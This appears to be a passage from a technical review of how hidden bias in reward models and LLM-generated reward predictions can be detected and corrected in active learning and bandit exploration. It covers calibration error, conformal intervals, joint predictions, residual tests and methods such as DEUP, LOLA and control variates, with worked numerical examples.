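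Dwaracherla and colleagues report that their simulator, based on Gemini Pro, correctly predicted about 75% of held-out human judgements for both helpfulness and harmlessness. This accuracy is weak evidence about bias, because raters often disagree. When the simulator judges the same pair of responses twice, it makes the same choice only 62% of the time on average, as it would if it chose one response with 74% probability and the other with 26%. If human choices were equally noisy, even a simulator that knew the exact human probabilities would predict only about 74% of them. The simulator could therefore be unbiased, or the raters could be less noisy and the simulator could make large errors on some kinds of response.

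Two earlier experiments avoided simulated raters. In the moderation task, the rewards came from existing dataset labels, so an error that GPT-2 shared with another reward model could not be counted as correct. Thompson sampling still reduced regret, but the task was a choice between two actions, and the experiment did not measure how much of the reward model's error was bias. Gleave and Irving selected summary comparisons labelled by real people and found no uncertainty-based rule that clearly beat random selection. They used older, smaller models and a fixed pool of summaries, so simulated raters are not the only possible reason later results look better.

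### What fresh labels can correct

The results are still relevant to bias despite the simulator's limits. A simulator much larger than the learner can have preferences that the learner can't fully reproduce, which is partly why Asghari and colleagues chose a large one. The learner may therefore have systematic errors relative to the simulator, and any such errors lower the measured win rate. Choosing queries by disagreement still beat choosing them at random, so these errors did not cancel its advantage. If developers used the method with real raters, the labels would come from people, so the simulator's bias would not affect them.

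Online learning can also correct errors that a fixed dataset cannot. Offline RLHF collects labels only on responses from the original language model. If the reward model overrates a style that is rare in those responses, training can push the language model towards that style without any label contradicting the reward model. An online method collects labels on the new responses as they appear.

This correction comes from labelling current responses, which the online method with random pairs also does. Choosing pairs by variance may even slow the correction. Suppose eight of the sixteen responses to a prompt are lists and eight are ordinary prose. Raters are indifferent between the formats, but every ensemble member gives a list a 90% chance of beating prose. Of the 120 possible pairs, 64 compare a list with prose, so a random choice tests the error 53% of the time.

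The variance rule favours other pairs. For a small disagreement about the difference in reward, the spread in the predicted probability p is approximately

p(1 − p) × (spread in the reward difference)

The first factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but 0.09 at p = 0.9. If the members disagree equally about all the reward differences, a pair of lists or a pair of prose responses has a spread almost three times as large as a mixed pair. The shared error thus makes queries less likely to include the comparisons that would reveal it. Mixed pairs still get labels when the members disagree strongly about something else, such as whether an answer is correct.

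Meanwhile, the reward model keeps training the language model to write more lists. If all sixteen responses eventually become lists, no pair will contain both a list and prose, and even random queries cannot correct the error. The developers would have to get prose from another source, for example by including a response from the original language model in some pairs.

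## Which tests can tell bias from uncertainty?

If every member of an ensemble wrongly predicts that raters will prefer lists to prose, developers need evidence from outside the ensemble to notice the error. Many will already have checked the reward model's calibration by comparing its predicted probabilities with observed frequencies, but a good result is weak evidence that bias is absent.

### How calibration hides bias

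The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Developers sort the predictions into bins of similar probability and compute

ECE = Σ (share of cases in the bin) × |observed frequency − average prediction|

Suppose a model predicts a click rate of 0.6 for every headline, but half of the headlines have a true rate of 0.8 and the other half 0.4. All the predictions fall into one bin, readers click 60% of the time, and the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, although every prediction is off by 0.2. If the site also has an article with a known click rate of 0.7 and the model's reported uncertainty is small, the site will keep showing that article and never find the headlines at 0.8.

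A second model predicts 0.9 for the better headlines and 0.3 for the worse ones. Its ECE is 0.1, but the site makes the right choice every time when it uses this model. A lower ECE therefore doesn't guarantee better decisions. In Gleave and Irving's ensembles, for example, the probabilities were well calibrated, but disagreement among the members was a poor guide to error.

Calibration within groups is more informative. If the better headlines are questions, the ECE is 0.2 for questions and 0.2 for statements when computed separately. But someone has to think of the grouping, and every group needs its own outcomes. Ten yes-or-no features define 1,024 combinations, so collecting 25 outcomes for each requires 25,600 outcomes. Even then, a perfect model that predicts 0.6 would show an average gap of about 0.08 between its prediction and the observed rate in each group by chance.

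### What conformal intervals guarantee

Conformal prediction turns errors on held-out outcomes into intervals. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe a simple version:

1. Fit the reward model on one half of the outcomes.
2. For each outcome y in the other half, compute the size of the error, |y − f|.
3. For 90% intervals, find the number q that about 90% of these errors do not exceed. With 99 errors, it is the 90th smallest.
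4. Give every new response the interval f ± q.

If new cases come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, at least 90% of new outcomes will fall inside their intervals on average. This holds no matter how bad the model is, because the held-out errors include its bias, which widens the intervals.

However, the average can hide a group whose outcomes the intervals almost always miss. Suppose outcomes have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The model scores 95% of responses correctly but underrates the other 5%, which are hedged answers, by 2. Then q is about 0.97, and the intervals contain 95% of the outcomes for ordinary responses but only 2% of those for hedged answers.

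The width of the intervals is also a poor exploration bonus. The intervals cover single outcomes, so noise keeps them wide even when the model predicts the expected reward exactly. In the simple version, every response gets the same width, so adding the width to the scores doesn't change which response ranks first.

Ideally, the intervals would have the stated coverage for each individual input. Earlier work, which Barber and colleagues restate, proved that without assumptions about the data, this is impossible for continuous inputs unless the intervals are infinitely long on average. Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker requirement of 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of cases. Developers could meet it by using 99.5% intervals everywhere, since even if all the misses fell in one such subgroup, they would make up at most 5% of it. The paper proves that no method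 can do essentially better than this wasteful solution. Coverage is achievable for a limited collection of groups chosen in advance, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also gives procedures for large predefined groups.

### When the explorer chooses the cases

An exploration method breaks the assumption that new cases resemble the held-out ones. If the explorer in the example raises the share of hedged answers from 5% to 50%, the 90% intervals contain only about 48% of outcomes.

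Developers can correct for this by weighting the held-out errors. Each one gets the weight

w(x) = probability of x under the new selection / probability of x under the old selection

Errors on hedged answers then count ten times as much as before, errors on other answers count about half as much, and q rises to about 2.4. Coverage is back to 90%, but this is still an average of about 80% for hedged answers and nearly 100% for the rest. If the held-out data contain no hedged answers, there are no errors on such answers to give more weight to.

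An explorer also changes its selection after every outcome, so the shift builds up. In *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) prove that the method extends in principle to any such process with a known probability density. The general formula is impractical because it sums over every possible order of the data, and just 20 data points have more than two quintillion orders. The paper therefore approximates the weights using an explorer's own selection probabilities. With these weights, the method kept its coverage in simulated protein design and active learning tasks where existing methods lost it. The weights assume that selection changes which inputs appear but not how outcomes depend on an input, so they would be invalid if raters changed their standards along the way.

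Another family of methods, which *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) traces to work on adversarial data, adjusts its rule after each result. Prinster and colleagues note that the guarantees of these methods are most meaningful in the long run, so developers can't rely on them for a particular decision.

The same shift affects calibration checks. *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025) notes that choosing informative cases can leave a model with labels mainly from one subpopulation, such as the residents of one US state. It gives an estimator of calibration error that converges to the right value despite this selection.

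### Comparing uncertainty methods for reward models

*RewardUQ* applies calibration and related measures to four ways of adding uncertainty to a language-model reward model.

| Method | Source of the reported uncertainty | Language model during training |
|---|---|---|
| Head ensemble | 20 small networks on one embedding | Frozen |
| Adapter ensemble | 8 LoRA adapters, each with its own head | Changes through the adapters |
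| Dropout | 20 random masks on the last-layer embedding | Fine-tuned |
| Bayesian linear head | A normal distribution over the weights of one linear head | Frozen |

The dropout method fine-tunes the language model directly on preferences, without a reward head, and calculates a response's reward from how much more probable fine-tuning has made that response.

The researchers started from general Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and from Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion, which their developers had already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. They tested the adapter ensemble and the dropout method only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because of the computation required. The training sets were UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), Skywork (77,000) and Tulu 3 (273,000). All the final tests used RewardBench.

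For each pair of responses, the study counts the model's prediction as true if the model gives the preferred response the higher score, and as confident if the two responses' intervals don't overlap.

| | Confident, true | Unconfident, true | Confident, false | Unconfident, false | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40 | 40 | 5 | 15 | 0.34 |
| Model 2 | 40 | 40 | 15 | 5 | 0.06 |

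Both are right 80% of the time, but Model 2 gives no warning for most of its mistakes. With accuracy a, the ranking score in the last column is

(confident true) / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − (confident false) / ((1 − a) + 0.2a)

where the counts are shares of all pairs.

Unreported bias would show up as confident wrong predictions, but so would label noise. If 70% of raters prefer one response, even a perfect, fully informed model will be confident and still disagree with 30% of individual labels.

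*RewardUQ* also extends the ECE to bounds. It turns each pair of score intervals into a lower and an upper bound on the choice probability, sorts the upper bounds into bins, and computes

Σ (share of cases in the bin) × max(observed frequency − average upper bound, 0)

The lower bounds give the same number, because an upper bound for one response winning implies a lower bound for the other. This measure penalises only bounds that are too tight, so bounds of 0 and 1 for every pair would score perfectly. The ranking score does penalise very wide intervals, since they leave no confident true predictions. The bound measure also has the same weakness as the ECE. In the example with true rates of 0.8 and 0.4, an upper bound of 0.62 for every case has no error, although the true rate is 0.8 in half of the cases.

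The Bayesian linear head had the best ranking score in most settings but fell behind the head ensemble on UltraFeedback. Initialisation mattered most, with the two methods that freeze the language model doing much better when they started from a Skywork reward model. When they started from a general Qwen3 model, they did worse than the two methods that adapt the language model. Starting from a reward model has a drawback for exploration, because every head then inherits that model's biases, and Fein and colleagues found several in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series.

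The ECE was mostly below 0.10 and the bound error below 0.04, although the bound error jumped for the head ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. Gains in the ranking score shrank as models grew, which the authors attribute to overconfidence in larger models. They report that the share of confident false predictions fell more slowly with model size than the share of confident true ones rose. But they also describe their smaller models as slightly overconfident when certain, and they don't test the explanation separately.

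The Bayesian linear head has a further property that matters for bias. With a single embedding coordinate z, its reported uncertainty is

u = |z| / √(Σ d² + λ)

where d is the difference in z between the two responses in a training pair, and λ is a constant. Raters' choices don't appear in this formula. If every rater had chosen the opposite response, each d would change sign and u would stay the same. The number therefore measures how much data of a similar kind the model has seen, and it can't respond to how badly the predictions fit. The full Bayesian formula weights each pair by how close the predicted choice is, but the study leaves the weights out to save computation, as earlier work on active learning did.

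To measure the uncertainty estimates in isolation, the study left out reinforcement learning and exploration, so its rankings may not carry over to regret.

### Predicting several outcomes together

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives direct evidence that measures based on one outcome at a time can miss what an explorer needs. It distinguishes marginal predictions, each about a single outcome, from joint predictions, which give a probability to a whole series of outcomes. Only joint predictions differ between a fair coin and one that always lands on the same unknown side.

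The same difference can reveal unreported bias. Suppose article B has a true click rate of 0.7. One model gives probability 1 to a rate of 0.45, and a second gives equal probability to 0.2 and 0.7. Both predict 0.45 for the next reader. If seven of the next ten readers click, the loss (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that exact series) is 7.4 for the first model and 6.8 for the second. After 70 clicks from 100 readers, the losses are 73.8 and 61.8. The first model does worse because it gives no probability to its prediction being too high for all readers or too low for all of them.

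Wen and colleagues show that developers can estimate this joint loss from real outcomes. Developers can't calculate the excess loss, which is how far the joint loss is above the best achievable loss, but they can still rank models because the best achievable loss is the same for all of them. Wen and colleagues also prove that, when rewards are between 0 and 1 and depend only on the predicted outcomes, a decision based on the joint predictions of a model with excess loss δ earns at most √(2δ) less than one based on exact Bayesian predictions.

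*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) compares learning methods on this basis. A random neural network generates the true probabilities for a problem with two-dimensional inputs and two possible labels. Each method trains on between 1 and 1,000 labelled examples, then predicts either one label or ten together. The losses in the table are relative to the true probabilities.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Loss on one outcome | Loss on ten outcomes |
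|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 79.3% | 0.078 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Ensemble | 79.2% | 0.079 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Ensemble with random prior networks | 79.0% | 0.085 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 79.6% | 0.082 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

Langevin sampling is a slow approximation to exact Bayesian inference. The ordinary ensemble was barely better than a single network at predicting ten outcomes. Adding fixed random networks, a technique Asghari and colleagues later used for reward models, cut the joint loss by a quarter, but the resulting ensemble had the highest expected calibration error (ECE) in the table. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) reports that an epinet, the small add-on network in Felicioni and colleagues' moderation task, also improved joint predictions, with less computation.

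Osband and colleagues then used the methods for Thompson sampling with 1,000 actions and 50,000 rounds. Methods with better joint predictions had lower regret, but the quality of marginal predictions was not significantly related to regret. A later study, *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023), reported a correlation between prediction quality and bandit performance of 0.73 for joint predictions and −0.01 for marginal ones.

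In these experiments, though, the learning networks have much the same form as the network that generates the ground truth. Osband and colleagues got similar results after changing the generating network's size and activation function, but they did not include a feature that the learner could not represent. The correlations therefore come from tests in which the learner's model is nearly well specified.

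Choosing which outcomes to predict together is harder for language models. Ten random responses may have nothing in common, so predicting them jointly hardly differs from predicting them separately. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022) proposes dyadic sampling, which draws two inputs at random and has the model predict a longer series of outcomes at those two. This works with high-dimensional inputs, and the results on real datasets agreed with those from the testbed. Dyadic sampling reveals errors that repeat at one input, so a developer who suspects an error shared by all hedged answers would have to group such answers deliberately.

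### Average errors by group

The most direct test for bias is to collect fresh outcomes for a group of responses and average the signed residuals, y − f (outcome minus predicted reward). The model underrates the group if the average is clearly positive and overrates it if the average is clearly negative. Comparing the average with the reported uncertainty shows whether that uncertainty is large enough to account for the bias. Counterfactual pairs, which need no outcomes, can suggest which groups to test.

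With noise of standard deviation σ, the average of n residuals has a standard error of σ/√n. A bias b is two standard errors from zero when

n = (2σ/b)²

For σ = 0.5, about the standard deviation of a click or a choice between two similar responses, this gives 25 outcomes for a bias of 0.2 and 400 for a bias of 0.05, since the number of outcomes needed quadruples each time the bias halves.

These are minimum figures. With exactly 25 outcomes, noise will push the measured average below the two-standard-error threshold in half of all attempts. Detecting the bias four times out of five takes about 50 outcomes for a bias of 0.2 and 800 for 0.05. Testing many groups requires more outcomes per group, because about five in 100 unbiased groups will exceed two standard errors by chance. A threshold of 3.5 standard errors nearly eliminates these false alarms, but it raises the minimum to 77 outcomes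 per group for a bias of 0.2 and 1,225 for 0.05.

Outcomes collected by an explorer can make an unbiased model look biased. Suppose many articles have a true click rate of 0.5, and the model predicts 0.5 for each. The site shows each article once and gives nine more showings only to those that got a click. Half of the articles end with a click rate of 0 and the other half with an average of 0.55, so the average over articles is 0.275. A developer who averages residuals article by article would wrongly conclude that the model overrates them by 0.225. Pooling all showings avoids this error, because the site gets an average of 2.75 clicks from 5.5 showings per article, which is a rate of 0.5.

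Positive and negative biases within one group cancel in its average residual. If a model predicts 0.6 for equal numbers of headlines with true values of 0.8 and 0.4, the average residual is zero, and the biases appear only when the two sets are averaged separately.

### Squared errors and repeated outcomes

Squaring the residuals prevents this cancellation. For a given prediction f, the average squared residual on fresh outcomes is σ² + (μ − f)². If the reported uncertainty u matches the typical error, this average should be about σ² + u². A larger value suggests unreported bias, and a smaller one suggests spurious uncertainty.

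The hard part is estimating σ². Jiménez and colleagues showed that a model's own noise estimate includes its bias, so using that estimate can make the test pass when it should fail. The model that predicts 0.45 for both questions and statements has an average squared residual equal to the noise variance its prediction implies, so there appears to be no excess error.

Repeated outcomes let developers estimate the noise without relying on the model. If the site shows each headline to two readers, half the average squared difference between their responses estimates σ². In the example, this gives the true noise variance, and the model-based estimate exceeds it by the squared bias. For preference data, developers can ask two raters to compare the same pair of responses.

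This test doesn't require anyone to name the groups, but it needs far more data. With normal noise of standard deviation 0.5 and a known σ², a bias of 0.2 adds 0.04 to the average squared residual, which takes about 310 outcomes to detect at two standard errors. A bias of 0.05 takes about 80,000 outcomes, compared with 400 for signed residuals in the right group. If σ² is estimated from repeats, the 310 and 80,000 both increase.

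### Does the error fall as fast as the reported uncertainty?

Another test compares how the error and the reported uncertainty change as outcomes accumulate. The table shows a model with a constant bias of 0.1, whose reported uncertainty correctly describes the rest of its error.

| Outcomes | Reported uncertainty | Typical error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.141 | 1.4 |
| 400 | 0.050 | 0.112 | 2.2 |
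| 1,600 | 0.025 | 0.103 | 4.1 |
| 6,400 | 0.013 | 0.101 | 8.1 |

At 100 outcomes, a developer could mistake the gap for a slightly narrow interval. By 6,400 outcomes, the error has stopped falling while the reported uncertainty continues to shrink, which indicates unreported bias. If the error falls but the reported uncertainty doesn't, part of that uncertainty is spurious. If both stay flat, the reported uncertainty may match the size of the error, but an explorer that follows it will waste its queries.

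The new outcomes have to come from the group in question. A slow correction can also look like a permanent bias. If Christian and colleagues had stopped at 20,000 preference pairs, for example, they could have concluded that no amount of data would narrow the gap between Llama and Gemma.

### Planting a bias

On real data, the true expected reward is never known exactly. In a simulator it is, so developers can add an error of known size and watch what the explorer does with it:

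1. Train one reward model on correct simulated labels and another on labels that lower the reward of hedged answers by a fixed amount.
2. Let both explore with correct labels.
3. For hedged answers, record the error, the reported uncertainty and the number of queries over time.

If the second model's error stays large while its reported uncertainty is small and queries are rare, the explorer has stopped too early. If the reported uncertainty stays high after the error has disappeared, some of it is spurious. Developers can instead test for endless exploration by removing a relevant feature from the model's inputs, so that no label can correct the error, and checking whether the explorer eventually moves on.

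Taberner-Miller planted a bias by inverting a prior, and Austin and colleagues planted one by giving options misleading names, but neither experiment planted a bias in the preference data used to train a reward model. Planted errors are also usually simpler than real ones. An explorer that recovers from a planted length bias might still fail to recover from sycophancy, which is harder to separate from useful signals.

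### Random queries as a comparison

Finally, developers can run the same learner twice with the same number of outcomes, once with queries chosen by reported uncertainty and once with random queries. If the uncertainty-based run is no better, the reported uncertainty isn't helping find useful outcomes. Gleave and Irving found no improvement over random queries with summaries.

The comparison measures what developers care about, but it needs a lot of data. To put a two-percentage-point difference in win rate two standard errors from zero, each run needs about 5,000 independent test comparisons, and variation between training seeds increases the data needed. The comparison also doesn't show which error caused a poor result. Even a good result doesn't rule out shared bias, because an explorer can beat random queries on most responses and still neglect hedged answers. The final evaluation also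 needs outcomes from people, or at least from a source that doesn't share the reward model's biases.

Random queries also reach responses that the explorer has stopped choosing, so developers can apply the group tests to the outcomes of those responses. A rare group will need many random queries. If hedged answers make up 2% of responses, collecting 25 outcomes for them takes about 1,250 queries.

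| Test | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | Probabilities that are too high or too low on average | Opposite errors within a bin |
| Calibration within groups | Errors that differ between named groups | Groups nobody has named |
| Coverage of conformal intervals | Intervals that are too narrow on average | Groups with poor coverage; how much there is left to learn |
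| Share of confident false predictions | Mistakes without a warning | Whether bias or noisy labels caused them |
| Joint predictions | Overconfidence about errors that outcomes share | The direction of the error; errors shared by responses that nobody grouped |
| Signed residuals by group | The size and direction of a bias | Opposite errors within the group |
| Squared residuals with repeated outcomes | Unreported error of either sign, and spurious uncertainty | Small biases, unless there are very many outcomes |
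| Error and reported uncertainty as data grow | Error that persists while reported uncertainty shrinks, and the reverse | The difference between slow and permanent errors |
| Planted bias in a simulator | Stopping too early or exploring forever | Biases unlike the planted one |
| Comparison with random queries | Whether the reported uncertainty improves learning | The cause of a poor result; biases shared with the evaluator |

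## How can real outcomes be used to correct the bias?

When signed residuals reveal a bias in some group, they also measure its size. If hedged answers earn 0.2 more on average than the reward model predicts, developers can add 0.2 to its predictions for hedged answers. But someone first has to suspect that the predictions for hedged answers are biased. Researchers have proposed several methods that don't require identifying suspect groups in advance, and these differ mainly in what they still rely on the reward model's predictions for.

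### Predicting the error

In DEUP, Lahlou and colleagues have a second model, the error model, estimate the squared error that remains after subtracting the noise, (μ − f)², which includes bias as well as variance. Exploration runs as follows:

1. Fit the reward model to the outcomes so far.
2. Fit the error model to the squared errors recorded so far.
3. Choose the next query using the predicted reward and the predicted error, after subtracting the noise.
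4. Observe the outcome, and record the squared error before the reward model trains on it.
5. Add the outcome to the training data and start again.

Recorded errors go out of date as the model is retrained. An error from round 10 came from a model trained on only ten outcomes, which has been replaced by round 1,000. The error model therefore needs inputs besides the query, such as an estimate of how much training data lay near the query when the error was recorded, and the variance estimated there by an ensemble or similar method. In the paper's ablations, the query alone did not give reliable estimates. If there are no recorded errors at the start, developers can create some by training on part of the initial data and testing on the rest.

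For the headline model that predicts 0.45 for both questions and statements, DEUP would estimate an error of 0.25, the full size of the bias. But squaring removes the sign of the error, so questions and statements get the same bonus. If the site also has an article with a known click rate of 0.6, the new headlines rank above it because their prediction plus bonus is 0.70, and the site keeps showing them even though half are statements. Since the reward model can't learn the difference, the bonus never shrinks, and the site loses an average of 0.15 clicks per round compared with showing the known article.

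Because the second model takes data density as an input, developers could compare its predicted error at the current density with its predicted error at a higher density, and use only the difference as a bonus. For the headline model, the difference would be close to zero. Developers could also train the second model on the signed residuals y − f and add its output to the prediction. This removes the bias if the second model has an input that the reward model lacks, such as whether the headline ends in a question mark.

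The main experiments did not involve language models. On a ten-dimensional test function with many local peaks, a search guided by DEUP consistently reached the highest peak, while one guided by a Gaussian process's own uncertainty got stuck. The function has no noise, so DEUP did not need to subtract any. For an image classifier shown pictures from an unfamiliar dataset, DEUP's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the actual errors, compared with 0.38 for an ensemble.

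### Counting a prediction as part of an outcome

Pershin and colleagues keep the LLM's predictions but give each one less weight than a real outcome. Their learner is a linear UCB rule that stores a matrix A and a vector b for every option. After an outcome r for features x, it adds xxᵀ to A and r·x to b. For an option it did not choose, it adds the LLM's prediction r̂ with a weight w:

A ← A + w·xxᵀ and b ← b + w·r̂·x

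With a single feature that always equals 1, A is the number of observations and b is the number of clicks. A weight of 0.1 then means ten predictions count as much as one reader.

Suppose an article has n real outcomes with noise variance σ² and m predictions, each of which equals the true rate plus a bias β plus noise with variance s². In this simple case, ignoring regularisation, the estimate has

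bias = m·w·β / (n + m·w)

variance = (n·σ² + m·w²·s²) / (n + m·w)²

The paper's variance formula omits the n in front of σ², so without any predictions it would give σ²/n² instead of σ²/n.

Pershin and colleagues conclude that the best weight is proportional to 1/(β² + s²), which treats bias and noise alike. Minimising the squared bias plus the variance gives a different answer:

w = σ² / (m·β² + s²)

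Here, the bias counts m times as much because it repeats in every prediction, while the noise averages out. If the predictions have no noise, their total weight m·w should be σ²/β², however many there are. For article B, with a true rate of 0.6 and a prediction of 0.4, the outcome variance σ² is 0.24 and the squared bias β² is 0.04, so the predictions together should count as much as six real outcomes.

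Giving the prediction too much weight can make the estimate worse than leaving the prediction out. With ten real outcomes, the typical error of the estimate is 0.155 without the prediction, 0.122 if the prediction counts as six outcomes, and 0.163 if it counts as 40. But a prediction that is off by only 0.05 should count as about 100 outcomes.

A constant weight breaks this limit because the learner adds new predictions every round. If the site shows B in 1% of rounds and w is 0.1, then every 100 rounds add one real outcome and predictions with a total weight of 9.9. The estimate settles at about 0.42. Predictions also enlarge A, so B's exploration bonus shrinks even in rounds when nobody sees B. The paper therefore also proposes weights that decay over time. Decay stops new predictions from counting, but those already in A and b remain.

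### Prompts and the calibration gate

The paper's other safeguard, the calibration gate, sets the weight according to recent accuracy. Before each outcome arrives, the LLM predicts the reward of the chosen option. The learner updates a running average E of the squared errors, keeping 95% of the old value and adding 5% of the new error, and then sets

w = 0.3 · exp(−10 · E)

Pershin and colleagues tested versions of the method with GPT-4o-mini on two tasks. In the news task, the learner picked one of five articles for a reader. In the mushroom task, it decided whether to eat a mushroom described by codes for features such as odour. The table shows regret after 100 rounds with a single random seed.

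| Version | News | Mushrooms |
|---|---|---|
| No LLM | 32 | 265 |
| General prompt, weight 0.1 | 35 | 295 |
| General prompt with feature descriptions, weight 0.1 | not tested | 365 |
| Task-specific prompt, weight 0.1 | 26 | not tested |
| Task-specific prompt, gated weight | 33 | not tested |

Given a general prompt to estimate the reward an option would have produced, GPT-4o-mini gave hedged click probabilities of 0.2 to 0.5. The task-specific prompt listed the reader's last ten articles and requested the likelihood that the reader would click on each candidate. About 38% of rounds included an article that the reader had clicked, so the average click rate per article was only about 7.6%. The general prompt therefore produced a large overestimate that averaging would not remove. Pershin and colleagues conclude that prompt wording matters more than the weighting scheme. For the mushroom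 task, they have not yet tried the obvious prompt of asking whether the mushroom is safe to eat.

These differences are small for a single run. Eating a poisonous mushroom adds 40 points of regret, more than the gap between 265 and 295. In the news task, if 38 of the 100 rounds contained one clickable article, picking at random would give a regret of about 30, with a standard deviation of 2.5. Neither the learner without an LLM nor the gated version did better than that. Only the regret of 26 stands out, and more seeds would be needed to confirm it.

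The paper's explanation that the gate failed because it was too aggressive is inconsistent with its stated formula. The paper reports that E settled between 0.05 and 0.08 and that the weight fell below 0.02 by round 100. For those errors, the formula gives a weight between 0.13 and 0.18, and E would have to exceed 0.27 for the weight to drop below 0.02. If the program followed the formula, the gate gave the predictions more weight than the constant 0.1 used in the better run, so it cannot have removed their influence. The program may also have applied a decay over time that the paper doesn't describe.

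The small values of E do not show that the predictions were accurate either, because squared errors on clicks include noise. If every article had a click rate of 7.6%, predicting that rate exactly would give an average squared error of 0.076 × 0.924 ≈ 0.070, while always predicting zero would give 0.076. Both are within the reported range. The articles the learner chose may have had a different click rate, which would change these baselines.

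Noise also distorts the weight. A perfect predictor gets a weight of 0.15 at a click rate of 7.6% but only 0.025 at 50%, where individual clicks are harder to predict. A bias of 0.2 adds 0.04 to E, about as much as E fluctuates by chance at the 7.6% click rate. Developers could subtract an estimate of the noise, as DEUP does, or compare the LLM's errors with the learner's errors on the same outcomes.

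### Limiting the damage of a wrong prediction

LOLA, a method from Ye and colleagues, computes two upper confidence bounds for each headline. One uses only real clicks, and the other adds an LLM prediction weighted as 1,000 imaginary impressions. LOLA takes the smaller bound for each headline and shows the headline whose smaller bound is highest. It does not track the LLM's accuracy during exploration.

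The predictions come from a version of Llama-3-8B that the researchers fine-tuned on past experiments. They tried sample sizes from 600 to 1,400, and 1,000 did best. By the formula above, 1,000 impressions would be the right size if the predictions were typically off by about 0.4 percentage points, given Upworthy's average click rate of 1.35%.

In simulations based on Upworthy's click rates, LOLA got 7.0% more clicks than ordinary UCB with 50 impressions per headline and 2.2% more with 1,000. Always showing the headline the LLM predicted would do best matched LOLA at 50 impressions, but LOLA got 5.0% more clicks at 1,000. The second bound contributed little to these results. LOLA got 0.74% fewer clicks at 50 impressions and 0.47% more at 1,000 than a UCB rule that used only the bound with the LLM prediction.

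Taking the smaller bound protects against overestimates. If the LLM overrates a headline, the site shows it and collects clicks, the bound based on those clicks soon falls, and the site moves on to other headlines. This gives no protection against underestimates, because the smaller of the two bounds can't be higher than the one that includes the LLM's prediction. Ye and colleagues consider underestimates less risky because each test has only one best headline and several worse ones. But an underestimate can persist, since it doesn't lead the site to collect the clicks that would correct it.

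Suppose a headline has a true click rate of 2%, the LLM predicts 1%, and a competing headline's observed rate stays at 1.8%. With LOLA's settings, the site would first show the underrated headline after about 150,000 impressions, whereas the longest simulations had 1,000 per headline. Using the larger of the two upper confidence bounds would prevent this delay, but then LOLA's bound for a headline would never be below ordinary UCB's, and the site could no longer use the LLM's predictions to avoid exploring bad headlines.

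### Priors in a live service

*LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (Lee and Kang, 2026) reports a test on NAVER Webtoon, an online comics service. The service shows readers comments about comics they might like and counts a click as a reward. GPT-4.1 scored each comment, and the developers turned the score into a Beta prior for Thompson sampling, weighted as if the comment had already been shown 40 times. They compared two such priors with a uniform prior over four weeks in March and April 2026, with about 595,000 users in each group.

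The first prior adjusted the scores for how comments might appeal to men or women. It raised the overall click rate by 1.5%, but this difference was not statistically significant. The second favoured comments that conveyed what was distinctive about a comic, and it lowered the click rate by 5.7%. Readers in that group who clicked may have been slightly more likely to read the comic, but this result was not quite significant.

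Both priors did better on comments with little exposure. Among comments that already had 10 to 49 impressions, click rates were 9.5% higher with the first prior and 7.8% higher with the second than with the uniform prior. Beyond 200 impressions, the first prior's advantage fell to 3.1%, and the second prior did 4.2% worse than the uniform prior. However, each system determined which comments reached 10 or 200 impressions, so these comparisons may involve different comments.

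A prior worth 40 impressions makes up 77% of the evidence for the median comment, which had only 12 impressions per week. That share doesn't fall with time, because the system counts only the last seven days of clicks.

The scores were also on the wrong scale. The prompt told GPT-4.1 to place typical comments between 0.10 and 0.30, but the actual click rate was 1.8%. A uniform overestimate would not change the ranking of comments, but the differences between scores were also far larger than plausible differences between click rates. A comment with a score of 0.3 needs about 80 impressions to come down to the starting level of a comment with a score of 0.1, and most comments got fewer than that in a week. This may help explain why both LLM priors concentrated impressions on fewer comments than the uniform prior did.

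Rescaling the scores before deployment would have been a simple correction. Developers could have used a few thousand past impressions to fit a curve from scores to click rates, then used its output as the prior mean. The curve would correct the average level and spread, but not an error that affects only some of the comments with a given score.

### Cancelling the bias

Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards*, use predictions without relying on their average level at all. The idea comes from control variates, a statistical technique that uses one quantity to remove noise from another. Suppose an LLM predicts, from each reader's history, how likely that reader is to click on article B. The site has shown B to n readers and has predictions for N others who have not seen it. The estimate of B's click rate is

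average click − λ · (average prediction for the n readers − average prediction for the N others)

Suppose 66 of 100 readers click on B. The LLM predicted an average click probability of 0.43 for these readers and 0.40 for 10,000 others. The 100 readers were apparently a little keener than usual, so with λ = 1 we subtract the difference and estimate a click rate of 0.66 − 0.03 = 0.63. If B's true rate is 0.60, the LLM's average of 0.40 is far too low, but an error shared by all the predictions cancels out in the subtraction. Adding 0.3 to every prediction would still give an estimate of 0.63.

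The learner estimates λ from the readers for whom it has both a click and a prediction. When N is very large, the average for the other readers is practically fixed, and the variance of the estimate is

(σ² − 2λc + λ²v) / n

where c is the covariance between clicks and predictions and v is the variance of the predictions. The best choice is λ = c/v, which reduces the variance to

(1 − ρ²) · σ² / n

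where ρ is the correlation between clicks and predictions. If the correlation is 0.5, then 75 showings are worth 100. If it is zero, λ is close to zero and the method falls back on the ordinary average. Predictions on the wrong scale don't matter either, because λ adjusts for that too.

Ji and colleagues use this estimate in a UCB rule. They prove that, for normally distributed rewards and predictions, the main term of the rule's regret is as small as any consistently good method can achieve, whatever the size of the bias. In one simulation, the rule had less regret than ordinary UCB even though the best of the five options had the lowest average prediction.

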